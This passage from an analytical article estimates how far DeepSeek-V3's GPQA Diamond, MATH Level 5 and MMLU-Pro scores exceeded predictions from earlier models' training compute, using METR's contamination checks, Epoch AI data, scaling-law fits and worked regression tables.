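A high score can also come from memorised questions, since GPQA is public. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, checked for this in February 2025 as part of a wider evaluation without DeepSeek's involvement. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, METR gave the model three versions of the test: the original GPQA Diamond, a copy paraphrased by OpenAI's o1, and 18 unpublished GPQA questions. It asked each question four times.

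DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same on the paraphrased questions and around 10% better on the unpublished ones. Its results were close to those of the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and better than GPT-4o's. METR concluded that memorisation was unlikely to explain the GPQA score.

The paraphrased test is good evidence that the model hadn't simply learned the wording, but a model that had learned the underlying answers from the published questions would still do well on it. The unpublished questions can help detect that problem, but there are only 18 of them, so the standard error is over 11 points and a moderate boost from leaked questions could have gone unnoticed. Based on these results, METR also thought contamination of DeepSeek's other scores was less likely, but it didn't test them. Epoch AI advises particular caution with MATH Level 5 because many models have trained on similar mathematics.

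The rest of the evaluation tested whether DeepSeek-V3 could carry out long tasks by itself. METR gave it 83 tasks in areas such as software engineering, cyberattacks and AI research, which take human experts between five minutes and eight hours. A program prompted the model to make a plan, propose six commands and rate them, then ran the command with the highest rating. METR fitted a curve to the successes and failures and found that DeepSeek-V3 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 30 minutes. This was well above GPT-4o, level with the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and below both o1 and the October Claude. Epoch AI's page for the model now lists a METR figure of 18 minutes, possibly because METR had changed its collection of tasks by June 2025.

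DeepSeek-V3 did much worse on AI research. METR tested it on six tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems in which the model has to run experiments and improve code. For an eight-hour budget, METR made 16 half-hour attempts and kept the best. DeepSeek-V3 matched a human expert at the 24th percentile. It was level with Claude 3 Opus, an older model, and substantially behind both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including the one it had matched on GPQA. METR's summary places it very slightly ahead of GPT-4o on these tasks, but the results section places it behind.

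METR may have underestimated the model. DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same failed action or invented the output of a command, and METR thought this might come from a lack of training for such work. Switching to a better control program had already raised its results significantly, and METR spent less time on such improvements than it had for other models. Even so, the results are a reason not to draw broad conclusions from GPQA scores. A curve that predicts exam scores well could still predict research performance poorly, and regulators who use compute thresholds care about both.

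### Position on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) currently combines 59 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, into a single number for each model. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

DeepSeek-V3 has a score of 132. When it was released, it ranked 5th of the 87 models that Epoch AI tracked, nine points behind o1, which OpenAI had released nine days earlier. It now ranks 160th of 248, tied with Llama 4 Maverick and the far smaller Qwen3-8B, and the top score is 173. Leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Because how good a score looks depends on when the models it is compared with came out, the curve should use only models released before DeepSeek-V3.

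The index itself is less suitable for the comparison because it uses each model's best result on each benchmark across different settings, mixes independent scores with developers' own, and shifts slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data.

### The three scores

The predictions will be compared with these scores for the December 2024 chat model:

| Benchmark | Measured score | Who ran the test | Score from guessing | Standard error |
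|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 57% | Epoch AI | 25% | 3.5 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 65% | Epoch AI | about 0% | 1.3 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9% | DeepSeek | just over 10% | 0.4 points |

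## Choosing the earlier models and the curve

A forecaster in December 2024 who knew DeepSeek-V3's training compute still had to choose a set of earlier models and a curve to fit to them. For GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, the earlier models can come from a table Epoch AI compiled in autumn 2024. No similar table exists for MMLU-Pro, so its prediction has to rely on a regression that Mertens and colleagues published in 2026, with hindsight the forecaster would not have had.

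### Epoch AI's table

Epoch AI's table covers models released up to October 2024. It has both a compute estimate and a GPQA Diamond score for 20 of them, and both a compute estimate and a MATH Level 5 score for 12. Together that makes 22 models:

| Model | Released | Compute ($10^{24}$ FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.43 | 32% | 18% |
| Yi-34B | Nov 2023 | 0.61 | 16% | – |
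| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 0.72 | 30% | 8% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | May 2024 | 0.73 | 6% | – |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | Jan 2024 | 0.80 | 21% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 0.81 | 25% | – |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 | 42% | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 1.3 | 43% | – |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Feb 2024 | 1.3 | 29% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Sept 2024 | 1.8 | – | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 2.1 | 35% | 23% |
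| DBRX | March 2024 | 2.6 | 30% | – |
| Qwen2 72B | June 2024 | 3.0 | 38% | 43% |
| Hermes 2 Theta 70B | June 2024 | 6.3 | 37% | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Sept 2024 | 7.8 | – | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9 | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.9 | 45% | 39% |
| Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | 11 | 34% | 21% |
| GLM-4 | June 2024 | 12 | 36% | – |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 18 | 42% | – |
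| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 21 | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 38 | 51% | 45% |

Compute alone doesn't explain the differences in benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same compute figure and came out three months apart, but the newer model scored 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 17 points higher on MATH Level 5.

Every model was given the same prompt on each benchmark, so the scores are reasonably comparable with each other. They also seem comparable with the later run in which DeepSeek-V3 scored 57%. For example, the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 58% in this table and averaged 55% in Epoch AI's later runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

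Many of the best models of 2024 are missing from the fit because their developers didn't disclose enough to estimate compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both reached 58% on GPQA Diamond and o1-preview reached 70%, while the best model with a compute estimate reached 51%. The curve therefore mostly describes the scores that developers of open-weight models got from their compute.

### The cut-off date

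Every model in the fit should predate DeepSeek-V3, or the curve will already reflect some of the progress it is supposed to predict. That rules out the slopes in the text accompanying Epoch AI's table, which are about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute on GPQA Diamond, for models above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and about 17 points on MATH Level 5. The text mentions DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Small 3, so it describes a later version of the data that includes models from 2025.

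The slopes in the older table are lower. A least-squares line through all 20 GPQA scores rises by 10.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, and one through the 12 MATH scores by 10.5. Among the 14 GPQA models with at least $10^{24}$ FLOP, the rise is only 3.9 points. (These slopes, and the others below that use the table, are new calculations.)

Very old models cause the opposite problem. GPT-4's score reflects the methods of early 2023, so including it pulls the curve below the scores the same compute could produce in late 2024. Starting the curve earlier gives the forecaster more models to fit, but also more outdated ones.

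In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly such a curve becomes outdated, using thousands of open-weight models. They split the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, and fitted a curve to each period that was meant to have 98% of models below it. They then checked each curve against the next period's models. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models below the old curve stayed within two points of 98%. On MATH Level 5, too many newer models scored above the curve, especially in the earliest comparison.

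The same study estimates that, among models with 13 billion parameters, the score that only the top 2% exceeded rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start of its data and early 2026. A forecast from mid-2024 data should therefore be more accurate on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro than on MATH Level 5, where a curve fitted to data even a few months old could predict too low a score.

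### Fine-tuned copies and guessed compute

Anyone can train an open-weight model a little more and release the result under a new name. Hermes 2 Theta is a version of Llama 3 70B made this way. The two score 37% and 38% on GPQA Diamond, so including Hermes 2 Theta as well as Llama 3 70B adds almost no information about how compute affects scores.

One copy among 20 models does little harm, but public leaderboards contain far more copies. Mertens and colleagues took 770 of their 809 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and those 770 come from 211 base models. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used, Llama 3 8B alone is the base of 633 entries. Treating all the copies as independent would make a fit look much more certain than it is. Mertens and colleagues partly account for this by calculating standard errors that allow errors to be correlated among models from the same developer.

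Compute estimates vary in quality too. For most models in its table, Epoch AI had published parameter and token counts. For three it had much less:

- GLM-4's figure assumes 200 billion parameters, a number from outside speculation, and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.
- Mistral Large's figure starts from a press report that training cost less than €20 million, and converts the money into GPU-hours at an assumed price.
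- GPT-4's figure has a 90% interval from $8.2 \times 10^{24}$ to $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

GPT-4, Mistral Large and GLM-4 have high compute estimates and mediocre scores, so including them flattens the curve. Leaving them out raises the GPQA slope from 10.8 to 13.9 points. GLM-4 has no MATH Level 5 score, but leaving out the other two raises the slope on that benchmark from 10.5 to 17.6 points. That is close to the 17 points in Epoch AI's later text, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

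The main fit should still include these models, because dropping models after seeing where they fall lets the forecaster steer the result, and closed models are already scarce in the data. A second fit without them would show how much they affect the result.

### The average model or the best

An ordinary least-squares fit runs through the middle of the data, so it predicts the score of a typical developer's model. One could instead estimate what the best developers achieve, since DeepSeek was already known to be good.

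Zhang and colleagues take this approach using quantile regression, which penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for falling below a model's score as for lying the same distance above it. As a result, about 2% of models score above the curve. They chose this over taking the highest score at each compute level because a single dubious model can set the maximum. In their data, one copy of Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best copy scored 8%.

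The predictions depend heavily on whether the curve tracks average or best performance. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the upper curve gives 42% on GPQA, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 56% on MMLU-Pro. An average curve of similar shape through Epoch AI's table gives about 33% on GPQA Diamond and 21% on MATH Level 5. Some of that difference comes from the test setup and from the dates, because Zhang and colleagues fitted these upper curves to data from all periods together.

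Predicting from the average is better because an official who sees only a compute figure doesn't know whether the developer is one of the best. The residual is also meant to show how unusual DeepSeek-V3 was, and predicting from the top 2% would assume some exceptional performance in advance. The upper curve is still useful for judging whether a large residual is extraordinary or typical of a leading developer.

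### A straight line or an S-curve

A straight line through the raw scores is easy to fit and can include every model, but it extends above 100% and below the score expected from random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues compared an S-curve with a more flexible rising curve, a step function and a flat line that ignores compute. Each was meant to lie above 98% of newer models, and they measured how far the actual share was from that target. The average error was 2.2 points for the S-curve, 2.4 for the flexible curve, 2.8 for the step function and 3.6 for the flat line. Even the flat line's error was only 1.4 points larger than the S-curve's. When they fitted Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores, the S-curve and the flexible curve looked much the same.

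Another S-shaped option comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They model the normalised score $y$ as

$$-\ln y = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $C$ is training compute and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted separately for each benchmark. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as compute grows, so the score approaches 100%.

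Four of the earlier models can't be included in the log-odds fit for GPQA Diamond. Yi-34B, Yi-1.5 34B and DeepSeek LLM 67B scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and Llama 2 70B scored exactly 25%, so their normalised scores are zero or negative and have no log-odds. All four used little compute, and leaving them out raises the middle of the line but also flattens it. In straight-line fits to the raw scores, leaving them out raises the prediction at DeepSeek-V3's active parameter count from about 34% to 37% and lowers the prediction at its total count from about 47% to 43%. Krajewski and colleagues similarly exclude runs within five points of guessing, because such scores are too noisy to help the fit.

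### A separate line for each family

Ruan and colleagues avoid forcing all developers onto one line. They describe each model $m$ by a short list of general capabilities, $S_m$, which they extract from its scores on standard benchmarks. Three numbers were enough to capture about 97% of the variation in those scores, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Written for scores instead of errors, the main equations are

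$$\text{log-odds}(y_m) \approx \alpha + \beta \cdot S_m, \qquad S_m \approx \nu_f + \theta_f \log C_m.$$

The first converts capabilities into a score on a new task, and its coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every model. The second converts compute into capabilities, and each family $f$ has its own starting level $\nu_f$ and rate of improvement $\theta_f$. Substituting the second into the first gives the same log-odds line as before, but with a different intercept and slope for each family.

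Ruan and colleagues tested the first equation by fitting it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B ($8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP) and predicting the performance of the other 30. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Earlier researchers had thought that performance on these tasks couldn't be predicted from small models. Predictions from capabilities were accurate, with much smaller errors than predictions from raw FLOP. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves predicted the newer models' performance well.

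The accurate predictions start from a model's scores on other benchmarks, so they can't be made before the model exists. Predicting from compute instead requires $\nu_f$ and $\theta_f$ for DeepSeek's family, which the earlier DeepSeek models aren't enough to estimate reliably. DeepSeek LLM 67B scored 21% on GPQA Diamond with $0.80 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with $1.0 \times 10^{24}$. A straight line through those two points would pass 100% before compute had doubled again. The method works for families that keep roughly the same recipe across sizes, but DeepSeek changed its architecture between these two models.

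### The MMLU-Pro regression

Mertens and colleagues use a single slope for everyone but let the height of the line depend on when a model came out and who made it:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = -21.10 + 0.789 \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is model $i$'s normalised MMLU-Pro score and $C_i$ is its training compute. The period term $\delta_t$ is 0 for models released up to September 2023, 0.70 from October 2023 to June 2024, and 0.69 from July 2024 to March 2025. The developer term $\nu_j$ compares each developer with a group of small ones. It is 0.28 for DeepSeek, 0.54 for Meta, 0.67 for Alibaba's Qwen and 1.41 for Microsoft. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain.

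The equation explains 53% of the variation. Compute accounts for 32 percentage points of that, and the period and developer terms account for the rest. The slope has a standard error of 0.19, so values from about 0.4 to 1.2 are compatible with the data. The slope also depends on which models are in the sample. Among models from ten major developers, it is 1.10 for the half with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more, where DeepSeek-V3 belongs. Compute-equivalent factors change a lot with the slope. A residual of 0.5 in log-odds is equivalent to 4 times the compute at a slope of 0.79, but 12 times at 0.47.

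For 16 large closed models, Mertens and colleagues used guesses of parameter and token counts from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They repeated the analysis without those models and reached the same broad conclusions.

The more serious problem for this comparison is leakage, because the data run to March 2025 and include DeepSeek-V3 itself. Its compute is listed as $10^{25.8}$ FLOP, which matches the estimate based on total parameter count. As one of 809 models, it has little effect on the overall slope, but it can shift the DeepSeek term, which is estimated from only a handful of base models. The last period also includes models released after DeepSeek-V3, such as GPT-4.5.

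A forecaster can reduce the hindsight by using the period term for late 2023 to mid-2024, which is based only on models that were already out. Its value, 0.70, is almost identical to that of the later period. The forecaster can also use Meta's or Qwen's developer term, which depends much less on DeepSeek-V3 than DeepSeek's own does. The slope will still contain a little hindsight, so the MMLU-Pro prediction is more affected by it than the other two.

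### Predicting loss first

All the methods so far predict a score directly from compute or capabilities. Many developers instead first predict the loss and then convert it to a score. They fit a loss curve to a series of small models and extend it to the planned model's size. Meta used this method for Llama 3, predicting the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark questions.

The method can be accurate within one controlled series. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a forecast for a model that the researchers had left out of every fit. They predicted the answer loss on each of 17 tasks, converted the losses to scores and combined the scores. The predicted overall score was 0.384, and the measured score was 0.387.

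But an error in the first step carries into the second. Krajewski and colleagues compared the two-step method with direct curves on models they had trained themselves. They used runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, and the two versions of the two-step method had 6.4% and 6.7%. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the two-step method with an S-curve did not predict the larger models accurately, even though it had fitted the smaller ones better than one of the direct curves had.

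Sometimes benchmark scores even fall as loss improves. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes such a case in an experimental model. Its developers tried three versions of a later training stage, and each successive version had a lower final loss but worse benchmark results. They suspect the training text had drifted away from what the benchmarks test.

Comparing loss across developers is harder still, because each one measures it on different text. Even when every model is run on the same text, loss can be a poor guide to benchmark scores. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran 18 reasoning models from six families on the same text and compared their ranking by loss with their ranking by benchmark score. The correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A forecaster with finished models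 from many companies is better off predicting scores directly from compute.

### How often these predictions fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) provides the most pessimistic evidence. It re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study and finds that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no trend.

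Small changes in the experiment could also change the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed different trends between the two groups' results. On one common-sense test, scores went up and down in one study and rose steadily in the other. The groups had used different architectures and question formats, and one had offered fewer answer options.

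Lourie and colleagues' 39% figure counts a task as predictable only if a simple transformation of loss gave a straight line, so it isn't the success rate of the curves considered here. They counted tasks with a sudden S-shaped rise as failures because it is hard to extrapolate from the flat part of an S. That objection is weaker when the earlier models lie on both sides of the new one.

Krajewski and colleagues are much more optimistic. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments, and on 12 benchmarks their direct formula missed the larger models' scores by 2 points on average. The worst miss was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics. But they kept the training recipe fixed, tested no mixture-of-experts models and did no post-training. Their result shows that scores can follow compute closely when little else changes. Models from different companies differ in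 many other ways, so forecasts across companies should be expected to miss by well over 2 points on average.

### The fitted lines

The table shows how the slopes from Epoch AI's data depend on the choices above. The scatter is a model's typical distance from the line, in log-odds.

| Benchmark and models | Straight line: points per tenfold compute | Log-odds line: slope per tenfold compute | Log-odds scatter |
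|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, all 20 (16 in log-odds) | 10.8 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GPQA Diamond, no guessed compute, 17 (13 in log-odds) | 13.9 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| MATH Level 5, all 12 | 10.5 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| MATH Level 5, no guessed compute, 10 | 17.6 | 0.94 | 0.68 |

The main predictions will use the log-odds lines fitted to all the usable models, with the other lines as checks. The scatter is more than twice the 0.25 in the invented example, so the prediction intervals will be wide. On MATH Level 5, the main slope is so uncertain that it could be zero.

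The choice of line matters little for the active count. The 20 GPQA models have an average compute of about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on a log scale, close to DeepSeek-V3's $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, and lines through the same data differ least near the middle. At DeepSeek-V3's active count, the four GPQA lines are within 3 points of each other and the four MATH lines are within 6. The total count, $6.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, is higher than even Llama 3.1 405B's compute, and the GPQA lines there spread over about 10 points.

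## Predicted and measured scores when active parameters are counted

Counting only active parameters, DeepSeek-V3 took $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Qwen2 72B, released six months earlier, took $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and scored 38% on GPQA Diamond and 43% on MATH Level 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 57% and 65%. The next-closest models in training compute with GPQA scores, DBRX and Gemma 2 27B, scored 30% and 35%.

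DeepSeek-V3 therefore did much better than models with similar compute. A fitted line adds to this comparison because it uses all the earlier models and shows how far a typical model's score falls from its prediction. All the predictions below are new calculations from the published data, with DeepSeek-V3 at $\log_{10} C = 24.52$.

### GPQA Diamond

The simplest fit is a straight line through the raw scores, and it can include all 20 models in Epoch AI's table. The fourth column below gives the score on the fitted line at each model's compute.

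| Model | $\log_{10}$ compute | Score | Line | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 23.63 | 32% | 24.2% | +7.8 |
| Yi-34B | 23.79 | 16% | 25.8% | −9.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.86 | 30% | 26.6% | +3.4 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 23.86 | 6% | 26.7% | −20.7 |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 23.90 | 21% | 27.1% | −6.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23.91 | 25% | 27.1% | −2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 24.00 | 42% | 28.1% | +13.9 |
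| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 24.11 | 43% | 29.4% | +13.6 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 24.11 | 29% | 29.4% | −0.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 24.32 | 35% | 31.6% | +3.4 |
| DBRX | 24.41 | 30% | 32.6% | −2.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 24.48 | 38% | 33.3% | +4.7 |
| Hermes 2 Theta 70B | 24.80 | 37% | 36.8% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.90 | 38% | 37.9% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.90 | 45% | 37.9% | +7.1 |
| Mistral Large | 25.04 | 34% | 39.4% | −5.4 |
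| GLM-4 | 25.08 | 36% | 39.8% | −3.8 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 25.26 | 42% | 41.7% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 25.32 | 33% | 42.5% | −9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.58 | 51% | 45.2% | +5.8 |

Write $x_i$ for a model's log compute and $y_i$ for its score. The averages are $\bar{x} = 24.463$ and $\bar{y} = 33.15$. The slope of the least-squares line is

$$b = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2} = \frac{73.58}{6.79} \approx 10.8,$$

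so ten times the compute adds 10.8 points. The line always passes through the two averages, and DeepSeek-V3's compute is very close to the average:

$$\hat{y} = 33.15 + 10.83 \times (24.517 - 24.463) \approx 33.7\%.$$

The prediction interval depends on the scatter of the earlier models. Their squared residuals add up to 1,274. Dividing by 18 (20 models minus the two numbers that define the line) and taking the square root gives a typical scatter $s$ of 8.4 points. For a 95% interval with 18 degrees of freedom, the multiplier $t$ is 2.10, and

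$$33.7 \pm 2.10 \times 8.41 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{20} + 0.0004} \approx 33.7 \pm 18.1,$$

or roughly 16% to 52%. The last term under the root is almost zero because DeepSeek-V3 is so near the middle of the data. There is no need to widen the interval for the small size of the test, since the scatter already includes the sampling error in the earlier models' scores.

The measured score of 57% is above the interval. It is 23 points higher than predicted, a larger miss than for any of the 20 models used in the fit. If the line and its assumptions were right, a miss this large in either direction would happen about 1.5% of the time. Dividing the miss by the slope gives $23.3/10.83 \approx 2.15$ powers of ten, so the line would predict the measured score for a model trained with about 140 times as much compute.

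The main fit, the log-odds line, must exclude the four models that scored 25% or less. Fitted to the other 16, it predicts a score of 35.5%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 53%. Unlike the straight line's interval, this interval is entirely above the score expected from guessing. The residual is 21 points, or 1.52 in log-odds, and the compute-equivalent factor is about 760.

Log-odds have their own weakness on this benchmark, because they magnify small differences near the guessing level. Qwen1.5 72B scored 29% and Gemma 2 27B scored 35%, a gap of 1.0 in log-odds. The same gap separates 51% from 69%. A few lucky or unlucky answers by a weak model can therefore move the line a lot. The two methods have different faults, so it is reassuring that their predictions are within two points of each other.

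### Dropping the models that scored below chance

Yi-34B, Yi-1.5 34B and DeepSeek LLM 67B scored below chance. Epoch AI attributes such scores to models misunderstanding the question format, so these three results are poor measures of the models' scientific knowledge. They still strongly influence the straight-line fit, and Yi-1.5 34B alone accounts for a third of the squared scatter.

Refitting the line without these three raises the prediction only from 33.7% to 36.1%. The scatter falls from 8.4 points to 5.8, and the interval narrows to 23–49%. The residual falls to 21 points but is more surprising, because it rises from 2.7 to 3.5 times the standard error of a prediction.

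The slope changes far more. All three models were at the low end of the compute range, where they pulled the line down. Without them, the line rises by only 6.0 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the compute-equivalent factor increases from about 140 to about 3,000.

Other reasonable choices have the same effect. The next table includes the straight line fitted only to models trained with at least $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the fits that exclude the three models whose compute was mostly guesswork (GPT-4, Mistral Large and GLM-4).

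| GPQA Diamond fit | Prediction | 95% interval | Residual (points) | Compute-equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, all 20 models | 34% | 16–52% | +23 | 140 |
| Straight line, no guessed compute (17) | 35% | 17–54% | +22 | 36 |
| Straight line, no scores below chance (17) | 36% | 23–49% | +21 | 3,000 |
| Straight line, at least $10^{24}$ FLOP (14) | 37% | 24–51% | +20 | 120,000 |
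| Log-odds, all usable models (16) | 36% | 28–53% | +21 | 760 |
| Log-odds, no guessed compute (13) | 37% | 29–55% | +20 | 60 |

In every row, the measured score is above the interval and the residual is between 20 and 23 points. The compute-equivalent factor ranges from 36 to 120,000.

### MATH Level 5

The 12 models with MATH Level 5 scores have an average log compute of 24.61 and an average score of 30.25%. The same steps as before give a slope of 10.5 points and a prediction of

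$$30.25 + 10.54 \times (24.517 - 24.608) \approx 29.3\%.$$

DeepSeek-V3 scored 65%, which is 36 points above the prediction and just above the 95% interval of −4% to 63%. The interval is wide because models with similar compute scored very differently on this test, with a scatter of 14.5 points. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, for example, used almost the same compute but scored 58% and 22%.

A score of −4% is impossible. The straight-line method assumes that a model is as likely to land 30 points below the line as 30 points above it, but at this level of compute the line is only 29 points above zero. Log-odds avoid this problem and are also safer here than on GPQA Diamond. Guessing scores almost nothing on this benchmark, so every model can stay in the fit and none is close to a floor where log-odds become erratic.

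In log-odds, Llama 3 8B's 8% becomes −2.44 and Qwen2.5 72B's 58% becomes 0.32. The average is −0.942 and the slope is 0.605, so for DeepSeek-V3

$$-0.942 + 0.605 \times (24.517 - 24.608) \approx -0.997,$$

which converts back to a score of 27%. The 95% interval is 6% to 67%. In points the residual is 38, and in log-odds it is 1.62, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent factor of about 470.

Whether the MATH result is surprising at the 95% level depends on the curve used. The measured 65% is just above the straight-line interval, which ends at 63%, and just inside the log-odds interval, which ends at 67%. Neither outcome should carry much weight. DeepSeek-V3 scored far above the best guess, but the earlier models varied so much that a forecaster could not have ruled out a score like this.

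The compute-equivalent factor is even less informative here than on GPQA Diamond, because the 95% range for the log-odds slope, about −0.2 to 1.4, includes zero. With a slope of zero, extra compute wouldn't raise scores, so no amount of it would match DeepSeek-V3's advantage. In their analysis of frontier models, Zhang and colleagues likewise saw a clear gain from compute on GPQA Diamond but no pattern on MATH Level 5. Compute may still help with mathematics, since differences in training recipes can easily hide its effect among so few models.

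Without Mistral Large and GPT-4, the two models here whose compute is a guess, the log-odds prediction rises to 30% and the compute-equivalent factor falls to 35.

### MMLU-Pro

For MMLU-Pro, the prediction comes from the regression that Mertens and colleagues fitted to 809 models. Its inputs are DeepSeek-V3's log compute, the term for models released between July 2024 and March 2025, and the term for DeepSeek as a developer:

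$$-21.10 + 0.789 \times 24.52 + 0.69 + 0.28 \approx -0.78.$$

This converts to a normalised score of 31.4%. The leaderboard behind most of the data takes guessing to be worth 10%, so

$$\text{raw score} = 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.314 \approx 38\%.$$

Forum user ekurtic objected to this 10% figure in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* because 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options. The objection hardly affects the prediction, since the conversion back to a raw score uses the same 10% as the original normalisation. The data set lists DeepSeek-V3 at 73.2% normalised, which the formula converts to the 75.9% that DeepSeek reported.

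The residual is therefore about 38 points, or 1.79 in log-odds, and the compute-equivalent factor is about 180.

The 41-fold difference in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the main developers' models gives a rough prediction interval. At a slope of 0.789, a factor of 41 corresponds to a difference of 1.27 in log-odds. Those two percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution, so the standard deviation is about 0.50 and the 95% interval is roughly 23% to 59%. This interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the regression's coefficients as exact, but the measured score is 17 points above its upper end.

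A more serious problem is that this calculation mixes total and active parameter counts. The regression's data use the total count for DeepSeek-V3, and presumably for other mixture-of-experts models. This makes DeepSeek's models look less efficient than they would on the active count, so the DeepSeek term is too low. Combining that term with the active count makes the prediction too low, which exaggerates the residual.

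The two counts differ by 1.26 powers of ten. Even if every DeepSeek model in the data had its compute overstated by that much, correcting this would raise the DeepSeek term by only $0.789 \times 1.26 \approx 1.0$, assuming the slope stayed the same. The prediction would then be about 60%, still 16 points below the measured score. The real correction should be smaller, because DeepSeek's first model was dense and needs none.

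A forecaster could instead use Meta's or Qwen's developer term with the earlier period term, which covers late 2023 to mid-2024. The table shows these variants and the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues estimated for smaller groups of models.

| MMLU-Pro coefficients | Prediction | Residual (points) | Compute-equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models, DeepSeek's term | 38% | +38 | 180 |
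| All 809 models, Meta's term, earlier period | 44% | +32 | 86 |
| All 809 models, Qwen's term, earlier period | 46% | +30 | 58 |
| 122 models from major developers, DeepSeek's term | 43% | +33 | 58 |
| 61 larger models from major developers, DeepSeek's term | 55% | +21 | 130 |
| 61 larger models from major developers, Qwen's term, earlier period | 46% | +30 | 990 |

The 55% prediction seems the fairest because it is based on models of DeepSeek-V3's own class. It is also the most affected by hindsight, because the group is so small that DeepSeek-V3's own score has more influence on DeepSeek's term. Replacing that term with Qwen's and using the earlier period lowers the prediction to 46%.

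A strict MMLU-Pro comparison would require a new regression that uses active parameter counts for every mixture-of-experts model and excludes DeepSeek-V3. Until someone runs it, the best summary is a predicted score between 38% and 55%, with the middle of that range more credible than either end.

### Points or multiples of compute

The main results for the three benchmarks, using the log-odds line in each case, are as follows.

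| Benchmark | Predicted | 95% interval | Measured | Residual (points) | Residual (log-odds) | Compute-equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 36% | 28–53% | 57% | +21 | 1.52 | 760 |
| MATH Level 5 | 27% | 6–67% | 65% | +38 | 1.62 | 470 |
| MMLU-Pro | 38% | 23–59% (rough) | 75.9% | +38 | 1.79 | 180 |

The three surprises are related, because a generally strong model tends to do well on all three tests. A forecaster who was wrong about one would probably have been wrong about the others.

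The gap in points is more reliable than the compute-equivalent factor. On each benchmark, DeepSeek-V3's compute is near the middle of the data or well inside it, where the choice of line has little effect on the predicted score. The compute-equivalent factor is $10^{r/b}$ for a residual $r$ and a slope $b$, so any error in the slope affects the exponent. For the straight GPQA line through all 20 models, the 95% range for the slope is 4.1 to 17.6 points. For a residual of 23 points, the steeper slope gives a factor of 21 and the shallower one gives more than 500,000.

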